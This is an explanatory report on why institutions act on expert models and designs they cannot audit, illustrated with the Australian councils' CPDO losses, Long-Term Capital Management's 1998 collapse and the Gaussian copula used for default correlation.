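# Institutions that act on expert models and designs they cannot audit

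## What it means to act on something you cannot audit

Institutions regularly act on specialists' models, designs and plans that their own staff cannot examine. For example, a bank lends against a pricing model, a regulator approves software that will help fly an aircraft, or a public body buys a security because an agency has rated it highly. In this report, an *artifact* is the model, design or plan, and an *audit* is an examination of how it works and when it fails, good enough to find a serious fault before use. Acting without an audit usually does no harm, but the exceptions have caused large financial losses and many deaths. Since 2014, writers on artificial intelligence have debated the related question of whether people could safely carry out plans that a machine proposes and no person can understand.

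Between November 2006 and June 2007, thirteen local councils in New South Wales, Australia, bought about A$16 million of notes called constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs). The Dutch bank ABN Amro designed the notes, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated them AAA, its highest grade, and Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a firm the councils had dealt with for years, sold them. The notes collapsed in October 2008, and the councils got back less than a tenth of their principal. They sued, and the Federal Court found in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (Jagot, 2012) that the rating had been a decisive consideration for every one of them.

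Four roles in this story recur in the others. The *maker*, here ABN Amro, produces the artifact. The *checker*, S&P, is supposed to examine it and issues a verdict that others can use. The *decision-maker*, a council, acts on it. If it fails, somebody *bears the loss*, here the council and ultimately its residents. One party can hold several of these roles. LGFS kept about A$26 million of the notes on its own books, so it was adviser, decision-maker and loss-bearer at once. An airline, by contrast, decides to fly an aircraft, but its passengers bear much of the risk. When losses would fall on others, the decision-maker has less reason to pay for an audit, and the people at risk have no power to order one.

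### Why people rely on experts they cannot check

Jagot rejected the argument that the councils had themselves been negligent in buying, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld her finding against S&P, as Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) reports. According to Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*, the appeal court thought that council officers "could never have asked the right questions". S&P, however, took the view after losing its appeal in 2014 that investors must do their own due diligence.

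The philosopher John Hardwig had given a general defense of people in that position three decades earlier. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can still have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, because the expert is trained and has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. Hardwig holds that the layperson's belief in the claim is then rational, even if the layperson could not do the inquiry, judge its merits or understand it. Denying this leads to a paradox. Any complex culture holds far more relevant knowledge than one person can master, so if belief without personal evidence were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

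Hardwig argues that a person who tried to check everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to experts. A layperson's questions expose only the more obvious frauds. In practice, people consult another expert about the first, as they do when they rely on a credit rating. This is sensible, but it lengthens the chain of trust and leaves them still dependent on experts.

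Experts also rely on one another's work without being able to check it. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it had been produced. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and separate groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something vicariously, without holding the evidence, or only the community knows it. If a community can know something that some of its members do not, it can also know about a fault, and the person about to act may be the only member who is unaware of it.

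The defense holds only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence. In the Australian case, it did not for one crucial number, the volatility of the market on which the notes were a bet. The councils relied on S&P to check the notes, but S&P took that number on the word of ABN Amro, which had created them.

Hardwig also allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who may have an interest in the outcome, be lying or hiding a mistake, or be covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument and ignore the motive. A layperson also needs no technical skill to raise them. ABN Amro had engaged S&P to rate the notes, and a council officer who could not read a credit model could still have asked who had engaged the agency.

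Hardwig says that a person's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim, because the case for the claim is no stronger after the person hears of the expert's evidence than it was before. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* accepts the dependence on experts that Hardwig describes but rejects this "no-evidence thesis". Almassi's position is more useful to a decision-maker, because an expert's word does shift the odds that a claim is true, by an amount that depends on the expert and the question. Hardwig is right, though, that the expert's word adds nothing to what the expert has found.

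### Steps that nobody can follow

Somebody could explain every number in the physics paper, but this is not always true of numbers produced by computers. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to whether to accept its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He considers most computer simulations essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce. He distinguishes this from the division of labor among scientists, where no one person understands everything but people did carry out the parts.

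Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not come from human shortcomings such as a lack of skill, a failure to follow good practice or the limits of human nature, to which the usual accounts trace it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and treats opacity as a method's tendency to resist knowledge and understanding. On that reading, an artifact might remain opaque to someone who had a complete list of its steps, because they could not tell from the list when it would fail.

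An opaque artifact can still be audited, however, because an examiner can often learn a good deal from its inputs and outputs. Humphreys himself notes the old question of whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output in order to trust the reading. The rating of the councils' notes rested on simulations that were opaque in Humphreys's strict sense, since they typically ran to 100,000 random market histories and no analyst could have followed them all. But the fault was plainly visible in a single input, the volatility figure, which Jagot found that S&P could easily have calculated.

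### Impossible, obstructed or not made

After a failure, the people involved tend to say that the artifact was too complex to check. They may be right, but only if nobody at the time, even with full access and enough money, had a method that would have found the fault. A decision-maker's own ignorance is not enough. The council officers could not analyze a credit derivative, but other people could, and the expert witnesses in court did.

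The same excuse can also be used when a competent examiner was available but the people with the relevant information withheld it. Some potential buyers of the first ABN Amro notes asked whether S&P had allowed for one particular cost. ABN Amro chose not to pass the question to S&P because it feared reopening the rating.

In other cases, someone could have audited the model or design but didn't. In worse cases, someone found the fault and the institution went ahead anyway. S&P, for example, had already accepted that its volatility figure was too low when it rated the councils' notes AAA.

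These cases need different remedies. If an audit is impossible, a decision-maker can wait for better methods, risk less or decline to act. If someone is obstructing the audit, the remedy is a duty to disclose and the power to compel disclosure. If people could have looked and did not, or looked and kept quiet, more transparency will change little. It is more useful to examine who had a reason to look and who had the authority to stop the sale.

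The distinction can apply differently to different people and at different dates. In the case of these notes, the officers lacked the skill, ABN Amro withheld a question, and S&P neglected a calculation it could have done. Hindsight can also mislead, since almost any fault looks easy to find after it has done its damage. Showing that an audit was possible therefore requires evidence from before the failure about the data and methods available then. ABN Amro, for instance, had worked out the true volatility figure by 12 October 2006, before any council bought the notes.

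That is the test for each of the three main cases: the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly collapsed in 1998; the credit models that banks and rating agencies used before 2008; and the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The certainty trough

Decision-makers who cannot inspect an artifact can still look at how confident other people are in it, but they must decide whose confidence should count. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) says it is an oversimplification to assume that trust in a technology rises with knowledge of it, so that those nearest to it trust it most and the ignorant fear it. MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), drew a different curve relating trust to knowledge.

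The *certainty trough* is the dip in a graph that plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the making of the knowledge behind it. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge and have seen how much judgment went into it. It is lower among those who rely on the technology, manage it or have committed themselves to it, and who know it mainly through its results. It is highest among people who are hostile to the technology or to the institutions behind it. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a discussion group's blog post, describes a member of this last group in the missile case: Barry Goldwater, a supporter of bomber aircraft who made the doubtful accuracy of missiles an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

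The same post objects that the graph's single axis combines distance from the laboratory with political interest. The doubts of a bomber advocate such as Goldwater may come more from political interest. The objection is fair, but it mainly affects the right-hand side of the curve. The contrast between uneasy producers and untroubled users does not depend on Goldwater's motives. MacKenzie offers the curve as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, so it shows where doubt is likely, though some producers may have none.

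Decision-makers are mostly in the trough, and so are many of the people they consult. A committed user's confidence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, while specialists discuss among themselves the doubts that would help decision-makers. In October 2006, S&P employees complained to one another about how the agency had rated the ABN Amro product. Days later, LGFS bought the version that it went on to sell to the councils.

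### Indirect evidence and rare conditions

*Indirect evidence* is what decision-makers rely on in place of an audit, such as the maker's reputation, the artifact's track record, a rating or a certificate. Much of it is good evidence. Airline passengers cannot audit the plane they board, but they can rely on an enormous record of safe flights. Indirect evidence can miss *failure conditions*, the states of the world in which an artifact stops doing what its users rely on it to do. If such a state is rare, the track record may contain no instance of it.

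A flawed artifact might work perfectly in ordinary years but always fail under conditions that have a one-in-fifty chance of occurring in any given year. It would have about an 82 percent chance (0.98^10) of lasting ten years without a failure, while a sound artifact would be certain to. A buyer who starts at even odds between the two should therefore be only about 55 percent confident (1/1.82) that the artifact is sound after ten years without a failure. If the failure conditions instead had a one-in-two chance of occurring each year, fewer than one flawed artifact in a thousand would last ten years, and the same record would almost rule out the flaw. The record is stronger evidence in the second case because the failure conditions would almost certainly have occurred during those ten years.

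Some designs are built so that their ordinary performance looks especially good. ABN Amro compared the strategy behind its notes to that of a gambler who doubles the bet after each loss and recovers "most of the time." The strategy would fail if the cost of insuring corporate debt rose for a long time without returning to normal, as happened in 2007 and 2008.

A record can also mislead because observers misjudge what they have seen. During the Gulf War of 1991, television showed American Patriot missiles being launched night after night against Iraqi Scuds. This greatly reassured people within range of the Scuds, although analysts later questioned how well the Patriots had performed. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) describes how, on 25 February, the battery protecting the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud and launched nothing. The Scud killed 28 American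 soldiers. Investigators pointed to an error of 0.0001 percent in how the radar software represented time. Engineers had already found the error, but the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

Ratings and certificates go beyond a track record only as far as the checker has actually considered conditions that have not yet occurred. MacKenzie's other example is VIPER, a microchip that British defense researchers developed in the 1980s. Such a chip is too complex to test exhaustively, so VIPER's developers sought a mathematical proof that the detailed design matched its specification. That proof would have covered rare conditions as well as common ones. The press called the chip "mathematically perfect" and "failsafe", and a small firm put much of its capital into licensing the technology. Computer scientists at Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, then sharply criticized the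 claim of proof. Sales were disappointing, and the firm sued the Ministry of Defence but went out of business before a court could hear the case.

Indirect evidence can also look more plentiful than it is. Several endorsements are worth more than one only if the endorsers judged independently. A council that heard its neighbors were buying the ABN Amro notes learned very little, because the neighbors were relying on the same rating from the same seller.

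## Long-Term Capital Management and its lenders, 1994 to 1998

The councils that bought the ABN Amro notes had no credit analysts of their own, but the firms that lent to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) employed many people who could have examined what it was doing. These lenders included some of the largest banks and securities houses in the world. LTCM was a hedge fund, a private and lightly regulated partnership that invests money for wealthy people and institutions. It opened in February 1994 with $1.3 billion, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* (Edwards, 1999). John Meriwether, former head of bond trading at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, led the fund. His partners included David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, and the economists Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who won Nobel prizes for their work on pricing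 financial instruments. Investors earned 19.9 percent after fees in 1994, 42.8 percent in 1995, 40.8 percent in 1996 and 17.1 percent in 1997, but by the third week of September 1998 the fund was days from default.

Long-Term Capital Management's partners used a set of mathematical models to find trades and to estimate how much those trades could lose. The lenders also relied on these models indirectly whenever they decided how much to lend.

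### How a convergence trade works

LTCM specialized in *convergence trades*, which are bets that the prices of two similar assets will move closer together. Traders call this arbitrage, by which they mean, in MacKenzie's description, seeking low-risk profits from discrepancies in prices. One of LTCM's trades involved two United States government bonds. Investors will pay a little extra for the newest 30-year bond because it is the easiest to sell again quickly. A nearly identical bond with 29 years left to run is slightly cheaper, and therefore yields slightly more. LTCM bought the older bond and bet against the newer one. (Edwards describes this trade too, but his footnote has the two yields the wrong way round.)

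Suppose the older bond costs $99 and the newer one $100. The fund buys the older bond. It also makes a short sale of the newer one, borrowing it from another firm and selling it for $100 with a promise to return it later. After some months the Treasury issues another bond, the borrowed bond loses its special appeal, and both bonds sell for the same price. The fund sells the bond it owns, buys the other at that price to return to the lender, and keeps the $1 difference. It makes the same $1 whether that price is $90 or $110, because a change in interest rates moves both bonds together and the fund gains on one what it loses on the other.

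The fund is still exposed to the gap between the prices. If the gap widens to $2 before it closes, the fund has lost $1 on paper, and its lenders will almost immediately want cash or securities to cover that dollar, even if they agree that the gap must eventually close.

A profit of $1 on a $99 bond is about 1 percent, which would not have satisfied investors who were paying LTCM 2 percent of assets a year and 25 percent of new profits. LTCM therefore borrowed heavily through short-term loans called repurchase agreements, pledging the bonds it bought as security. A lender normally advances somewhat less than the bond is worth, and this shortfall, the initial margin, limits how much a fund can buy. LTCM negotiated zero initial margin, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) by GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress. By lending the full price of each bond, lenders largely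 let the fund decide how much to borrow.

LTCM held about $125 billion of assets on $4.8 billion of capital, a leverage of 26 to 1. A gain or loss of 1 percent on the assets, or $1.25 billion, therefore raised or reduced capital by about 26 percent, before interest. A loss of less than 4 percent would have used up all the capital. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official inquiry by the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators who form the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, is the source of these figures. The ratio compares assets in August 1998 with capital in January, so it understates the leverage at the end.

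The partners had chosen to run this much leverage. At the end of 1997 they returned $2.7 billion to investors, saying that opportunities had diminished, but apparently did not reduce the fund's positions. The payout raised leverage from about 17 to 1 to about 27 to 1, on year-end assets of $129 billion. These ratios leave out most of the exposure from derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. By August 1998 LTCM's derivatives had a face value of about $1.4 trillion. Face value greatly overstates the amount at risk in most such contracts, but the contracts made the fund's losses much harder to estimate from its balance sheet.

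### Value-at-risk and the diversification assumption

Whether 26 to 1 was reckless depends on how much the assets could lose at once. The usual measure was *value-at-risk*, which Jorion (2018), in *Risk Management for Alternative Investments*, defines as the worst loss at a specified confidence level. If a fund has a one-day value-at-risk of $100 million at 99 percent confidence, it expects to lose more than $100 million on one trading day in a hundred. Value-at-risk does not measure how much more it could lose. From the end of 1997, regulators let commercial banks use their own value-at-risk models to set the capital they held against market losses, as Jorion notes in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*.

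To compute value-at-risk for a whole portfolio, an analyst has to assume how closely the trades move together. Take 100 trades whose profits each have a standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, of $10 million. If the trades are unrelated, losses on some will largely cancel gains on others, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 100 × 10², which is $100 million. If every pair of trades has a correlation of 0.3, the analyst must add a term for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs:

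√(100 × 10² + 9,900 × 0.3 × 10²) ≈ 554, or $554 million.

With a correlation of 0.3, each trade is as risky as before, but the portfolio is more than five times as risky. If profits follow a bell curve, the value-at-risk at 99 percent confidence rises from about $233 million to about $1.29 billion. An analyst who assumed no correlation would consider a $1 billion loss a ten-standard-deviation event, which should never happen in the life of the universe. At a correlation of 0.3, it is a 1.8-standard-deviation event and should happen about one time in 28. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would hardly matter for a single pair of trades, raises the portfolio's standard deviation from $100 million to $244 million. A similar assumption about borrowers failed in the credit models used before 2008.

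Before the crisis, LTCM said that its positions carried about as much risk as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500, and that its results would be essentially uncorrelated with the stock market. This was plausible only if its trades were largely unrelated to one another. The fund had over 60,000 trades in bonds, shares and derivatives across North America, Europe and Asia, but most were bets that some gap in prices would narrow. The Working Group concluded that the fund had diversified across markets but not very well across strategies, and that both LTCM and its lenders had apparently overlooked this.

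### What the lenders could see

Each lender knew its own trades with LTCM. The balance sheet and income statement it received from the fund showed the overall leverage but very little about what the fund was betting on or how concentrated the bets were. About 75 firms lent to LTCM through repurchase agreements and about 50 traded derivatives with it, but none of them could see the fund's agreements with the others. In a few futures markets LTCM held well over 10 percent of all open contracts, so it could not have sold quickly without moving the price against itself.

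Most lenders felt safe because they held collateral. Suppose a contract with LTCM had moved $10 million in a bank's favor. LTCM would hand over $10 million of securities, and the bank's *current exposure* would be zero. But if LTCM then defaulted, the bank would have to replace the contract, and by then that might cost another $5 million. The bank would lose that $5 million unless it had asked in advance for collateral against such *potential future exposure*, which LTCM's derivatives counterparties generally had not done. A default would also have sent dozens of firms into the same markets on the same day, raising the cost of replacement for all of them.

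Patrick Parkinson, a senior Federal Reserve economist, told Congress in *Hedge funds, leverage, and the lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (Parkinson, 1999) that few, if any, of LTCM's counterparties seemed to have understood its risk profile, especially its very large positions in thinly traded markets.

Government supervisors saw little more. LTCM sent its 1997 accounts, which showed leverage of 28 to 1 and more than $1 trillion of derivatives, to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator. The CFTC's staff reviewed them along with more than a thousand other such statements and found no compliance problem, but it was not their job to judge whether the fund was taking too much risk. Bank examiners focused on each bank's largest exposures after deducting collateral, and by that measure LTCM was small. Days before officials visited LTCM to discuss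 its troubles, the chairman of the Federal Reserve testified that hedge funds "were strongly regulated by those who lend the money." The supervisors were relying on the lenders to check the fund, although the lenders themselves depended largely on its partners.

### Why they lent anyway

The Working Group gives three reasons why lenders and investors accepted so little information: the partners' stature, the fund's impressive track record and the chance to profit from a significant relationship with it. GAO reports that regulators described a "halo" effect, in which lenders appeared to rely on the partners' credentials instead of ordinary credit analysis. Jacobs (1999) blames the mystique of mathematics, which made the fund seem infallible.

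The credentials were evidence of skill in valuing bonds, but much weaker evidence about how much to borrow, which the Working Group describes as a matter for managers' judgment. The track record was even weaker evidence about borrowing, because the fund could easily have had four good years without meeting the rare conditions in which it would fail.

Profit also gave lenders a reason not to press their questions. Banks and securities firms were competing for hedge fund business after several good years, and LTCM was a large customer willing to take on risks they wanted to shed. Some people at the lenders had also invested their own money in the fund. According to a university teaching text, *Case Study*, the president of Bear Stearns and his deputy were among the fund's 80 founding investors, each of whom put in at least $10 million. Bear Stearns kept the fund's records and settled its trades.

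In 1997 the Swiss bank UBS went further than lending and sold LTCM an option to buy a million of the fund's own shares, then worth about $800 million, for a premium of $300 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Long Term Capital Management*. UBS bought a million shares itself so that it could deliver them if the option was exercised. The option holder would get most of the gain if the shares rose, but could let the option lapse if they fell, leaving UBS with the loss. The premium would normally have offset part of that loss, but UBS in effect lent the $300 million back to the fund.

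UBS wanted to invest in LTCM's fund, which was closed to most outsiders, and to build a closer client relationship with the firm. LTCM soon became the biggest client of the bank's hedge fund desk, paying $15 million a year in fees. But to price the option, UBS would have needed to estimate how much the fund's value could swing. An estimate based on LTCM's unusually steady returns would have been low, and a better one would have required knowledge of its positions. The fund lost almost 90 percent of its capital in 1998. A fall of that size would take about $700 million off shares bought for $800 million, equal to nearly fifty years of the fees.

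LTCM officials told GAO that some firms had refused to compromise their standards because they believed the fund would not tell them enough about its strategies.

### August and September 1998

Prices began to move against LTCM in the spring of 1998, as the Asian financial crisis that had started the previous year continued. By 31 July its capital was down about 15 percent for the year, to $4.1 billion. On 17 August Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payment on $13.5 billion of its debt. Some Russian banks then refused to honor contracts they had sold to protect customers against a fall in the ruble.

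Investors around the world sold assets that were risky or hard to sell and bought the safest and most easily traded bonds. LTCM owned many of the assets they were selling and had sold short the bonds they were buying, so it lost on both. The gap between yields on emerging-market bonds and comparable American government bonds widened from 6 percentage points in July to 17 by 10 September. LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, which left it with $2.3 billion in capital. It held $125 billion in assets, so its leverage was now about 54 to 1, although it had bought nothing new.

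The fund could not stop its losses by selling its positions, because they were so large that selling them pushed prices down further. Lenders that had been flexible became strict. Several tried to value LTCM's positions at what they would fetch in a forced sale, which entitled them to more collateral and drained the fund of cash. By mid-September its capital had fallen to $600 million, and officials thought it might default as early as Wednesday, 23 September.

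LTCM estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest counterparties a combined $3 billion to $5 billion. On the evening of 23 September, fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided the meeting rooms and urged the firms to find a solution, but contributed no public money. Edwards reports that the partners' stakes, worth $1.6 billion earlier in the year, had fallen to about $30 million.

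### Short histories, imitation and leverage

About 80 percent of LTCM's balance-sheet positions were in the government bonds of seven rich countries. As MacKenzie wrote in *Fear in the Markets*, for the London Review of Books, the fund had largely avoided emerging markets and tried to insulate itself from general market movements. Russia's default should therefore have done it little direct harm.

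Flawed models are one explanation. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, argues that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on short-term history and concentrated its bets. He also criticizes it for using the same covariance matrix, a table of estimates of how much each trade varies and how closely each pair moves together, both to choose positions and to measure their risk. Any such table, estimated from limited data, will understate some risks by chance. A trader who uses it to seek the most profit per unit of risk will invest heavily in the trades whose risks it understates, and the portfolio will then look safe when measured with the same table. Jorion thinks this steered LTCM toward positions that resembled selling options, which brings in a small, steady income but occasionally causes a very large loss.

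A longer run of data would have included more crises but might still not have contained the correlations of 1998. MacKenzie (2003), in *Long-Term Capital Management and the Sociology of Arbitrage*, uses interviews and price movements to argue that other traders had copied the fund's strategies. Together they held what he calls a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions, so trades with no economic connection had the same owners. When those owners lost money in Russia, they sold positions elsewhere to raise cash, which pushed prices against everyone who held the same trades and forced further sales. On this account, the strategy's success helped cause the correlations by attracting imitators, so data from before the copying would not have shown them.

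Interviews with participants should be treated with some caution, because people who lost money in a crisis have reason to prefer an account that does not blame their own models. But MacKenzie's explanation fits several facts that a simple modeling error would not explain. Other arbitrageurs fled the market even as the price gaps became more attractive, which is odd unless they were being forced out or feared they would be. In 1997 LTCM said that its opportunities had diminished, as one would expect if imitators had been competing away its profits. The fund also reportedly made more than $700 million in the months after its rescue, so its partners may have been right that many of the gaps would close but underestimated how wide they could become first.

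The Working Group treated excessive leverage as the central problem, and the arithmetic supports that view. Between January and mid-September LTCM lost about $4.2 billion, or 3.4 percent of its $125 billion in assets. If it had run the same mix of trades at 10 to 1 leverage, with its derivatives reduced in proportion, it would have lost about a third of its capital and survived. Its smaller positions would also have been easier to sell. Tepper and Borowiecki (2014) later calculated that a forced liquidation of the fund had threatened to destabilize some financial markets, particularly bank funding and equity volatility.

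Leverage alone cannot explain LTCM's ruin. GAO found that Goldman Sachs had a leverage ratio of 34 to 1 in 1998, Merrill Lynch 30 to 1 and Lehman Brothers 28 to 1, and all three survived the year. Their assets were less volatile, and they had other sources of income and funding. LTCM was ruined by a ratio of 26 to 1 on trades that could all lose together, financed by lenders who could demand more collateral every day. Imitation best explains why the trades fell together so violently, and the short histories help explain why the fund did not expect it. With much less leverage, the fund could have been wrong about both and still survived.

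### Which checks were possible

LTCM's lenders could have made a proper check, but most did not. They had written policies that called for one and the staff to carry it out. LTCM obstructed them by disclosing little. Even after the rescue, the chairman of the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services complained in *The President's Working Group Study on Hedge Funds* (1999) that the partners persistently refused to give a public account of their trading. But the lenders could have refused to lend until LTCM told them more, and some firms did decline to lend because of its silence. GAO's main finding was that the lenders had failed to enforce their own standards.

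The lenders also had less reason to scrutinize LTCM than the scale of the crisis suggests. A default might have cost some of the rescuing firms $300 million to $500 million each, a painful loss but not one that threatened their solvency. The greater danger was to markets as a whole. Firms that had never dealt with LTCM would have borne part of the damage, and no lender stood to gain by preventing that.

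Even LTCM could not have calculated how strongly its trades would move together in a panic, because nobody, inside the fund or outside, had a full list of which other traders held the same positions. But the partners knew their own positions, so they could have assumed that every price gap would widen at once, worked out the loss and compared it with their capital. The Working Group says that it does not know how large a margin of error they allowed. If they did make this calculation, they either assumed too small a shock or accepted the result. They had a strong incentive to get it right, because they had staked $1.6 billion of their own wealth. They seem to have been as confident as their customers, unlike the uneasy producers in MacKenzie's certainty trough.

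### What the 1999 reports asked for

In April 1999, the Working Group recommended that large hedge funds publish quarterly reports with meaningful measures of risk, such as value-at-risk or stress test results. A *stress test* estimates the loss in a specified bad scenario, however unlikely. The group also wanted public companies to disclose their exposure to highly leveraged institutions. It wanted lenders to measure potential future exposure, test their models against actual results and consider what would happen if markets seized up. By then, American bank supervisors had told senior managers and directors that they must understand the weaknesses of their risk models, including the risk that historical correlations might break down. Supervisors later turned such demands into formal rules on how banks should check their models.

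The group preferred to strengthen the discipline that lenders impose on hedge funds rather than ask for direct regulation, although it acknowledged that this discipline had largely broken down. GAO reported in October that this might not go far enough. Much of the lending to LTCM had come from affiliates of securities firms that neither the CFTC nor the Securities and Exchange Commission could fully supervise. GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the two agencies power to examine those affiliates, set capital standards for them and take enforcement action. It also recommended that the regulators coordinate, since each had some information about LTCM but none had thought it important enough to share.

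At the May 1999 hearing, Marge Roukema, who chaired the House subcommittee on financial institutions, raised a difficulty with any new guidance. She said some observers thought lenders already had adequate guidance and had not followed it. Lenders tightened their terms after the rescue, demanding more information and more collateral from hedge funds, but the Working Group noted that they had already begun to loosen those terms by April 1999.

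## The Gaussian copula and the people who built it, 1997 to 2005

LTCM and its lenders underestimated how many separate trades could lose money at once. Anyone who holds many loans faces the same problem, because a recession that ruins one company will probably hurt many others. *Default correlation* is the degree to which borrowers tend to fail together. From the late 1990s, banks and rating agencies accounted for it with a type of model now called the *Gaussian copula*, a formula that combines separate default probabilities into one probability distribution of joint losses. After the crash of 2008, a magazine called it "the formula that killed Wall Street", but many of the people who built it had disliked it for years.

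### Pools and tranches

The formula mattered most for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank sets up a separate company or trust, which buys a pool of loans or bonds and raises the money by selling claims on the pool's income. The claims come in layers called *tranches*, and a tranche loses money only after losses have used up the layers below it.

Suppose a pool holds 100 loans of $1 million each, every borrower has a 5 percent chance of default, and lenders recover nothing from a borrower who defaults. The lowest tranche, called equity, takes the first $5 million of losses. The middle tranche, called mezzanine, takes the next $15 million, and the senior tranche takes anything above $20 million. If eight borrowers default, the equity investors lose everything, the mezzanine investors lose $3 million and the senior investors lose nothing. The lower tranches pay more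 interest because they carry more risk.

The expected loss on the whole pool is $5 million whatever the correlation, but correlation affects who bears it. If borrowers default independently, the chance that more than 20 of them default is about one in fifty million, and the senior tranche is almost perfectly safe. If they all default together or not at all, there is a 95 percent chance that nobody loses anything and a 5 percent chance that everybody loses everything. The senior investors are far worse off in the second case, while the equity investors are better off, because independent defaults would probably have cost them most of their money.

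### Vasicek's one-factor model

Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who had left Czechoslovakia after the Soviet invasion, developed the first version of the model in the 1980s. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* that he was working for a firm that wanted banks to swap some of their loans for shares in a much larger pool. To set fair terms, he needed to know how likely it was that many borrowers would default at once. The banks showed no interest, but Vasicek wrote up the mathematics in confidential notes. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991) brings those notes together.

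He started from the idea that a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan falls due. Each borrower therefore has a *latent value*, a standardized measure of how its assets have performed by that date:

V = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Z

M stands for the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower. Z stands for luck, and each borrower has their own Z. M and all the Zs are independent random numbers drawn from the standard bell curve, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the two weights are ρ and 1−ρ, which add up to 1, so V follows the same bell curve. Any two borrowers share only M, so the correlation between their latent values is exactly ρ.

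The borrower defaults if V < Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is the borrower's probability of default. Φ(v) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below v, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For p = 5 percent, Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.645, because 5 percent of draws fall below that number. (The correlation between the defaults themselves is lower than ρ. With p at 5 percent and ρ at 0.3, it is just under 0.1.)

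Vasicek then worked out the losses on a very large pool of equal loans. First, suppose the state of the economy is already known. A borrower defaults if its own luck is bad enough, that is, if Z is less than (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M)/√(1−ρ). The probability of this is

p(M) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M)/√(1−ρ)).

Once M is fixed, only the Zs remain random, and they are independent. In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, and the share of borrowers who default is simply p(M). That share is higher when the economy is worse. It exceeds some level x whenever M is below the value at which p(M) equals x. Setting p(M) = x and solving for M gives (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x))/√ρ. Since M follows the standard bell curve, the result is

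P(loss share above x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x))/√ρ).

"Gaussian" refers to the bell curve of the latent values. The losses do not follow a bell curve, as Vasicek (2002) shows in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*. In the model, a lender whose borrowers each have a 1 percent chance of default, with ρ at 0.4, needs capital of 11 standard deviations to be 99.9 percent sure of surviving. If losses followed a bell curve, it would need 3.1. Vasicek also found that the formula closely matched the worst losses in a computer simulation of a real bank's 479 loans, although these differed greatly in size and risk. The comparison was a good test of his mathematical shortcut, but it could not test whether real borrowers behave like simulated ones.

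He had almost no data on how companies' assets moved together. According to MacKenzie and Spears, he simply used the standard model of asset prices and the most familiar way of correlating them.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

In the example above, the senior tranche loses money if more than 20 percent of the pool defaults. With p = 5 percent and ρ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.842, so the chance for a very large pool is

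Φ((−1.645 + 0.949 × 0.842)/0.316) = Φ(−2.68), or about 0.4 percent.

The economy has to be 2.68 standard deviations worse than average before the senior tranche loses anything. If ρ is 0.3, it has to be only 1.72 standard deviations worse, and the chance of a loss rises to 4.3 percent.

| Default probability (p) | Correlation (ρ) | Chance that more than 20% of the pool defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
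| 6% | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 14.6% |

An analyst who puts the default probability at 5 percent when it is 6 percent makes an error that few people would notice, but it understates the senior tranche's risk by more than half. If the true default probability is 10 percent, the risk is about 17 times what the analyst thinks, and if the true correlation is also 0.3, it is almost 40 times. The lower layers are much less sensitive to correlation. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the chance that losses exceed 5 percent of the pool from 39 percent to 31 percent. These errors matter most for the tranche that looks safest, whose buyers usually want to avoid risk.

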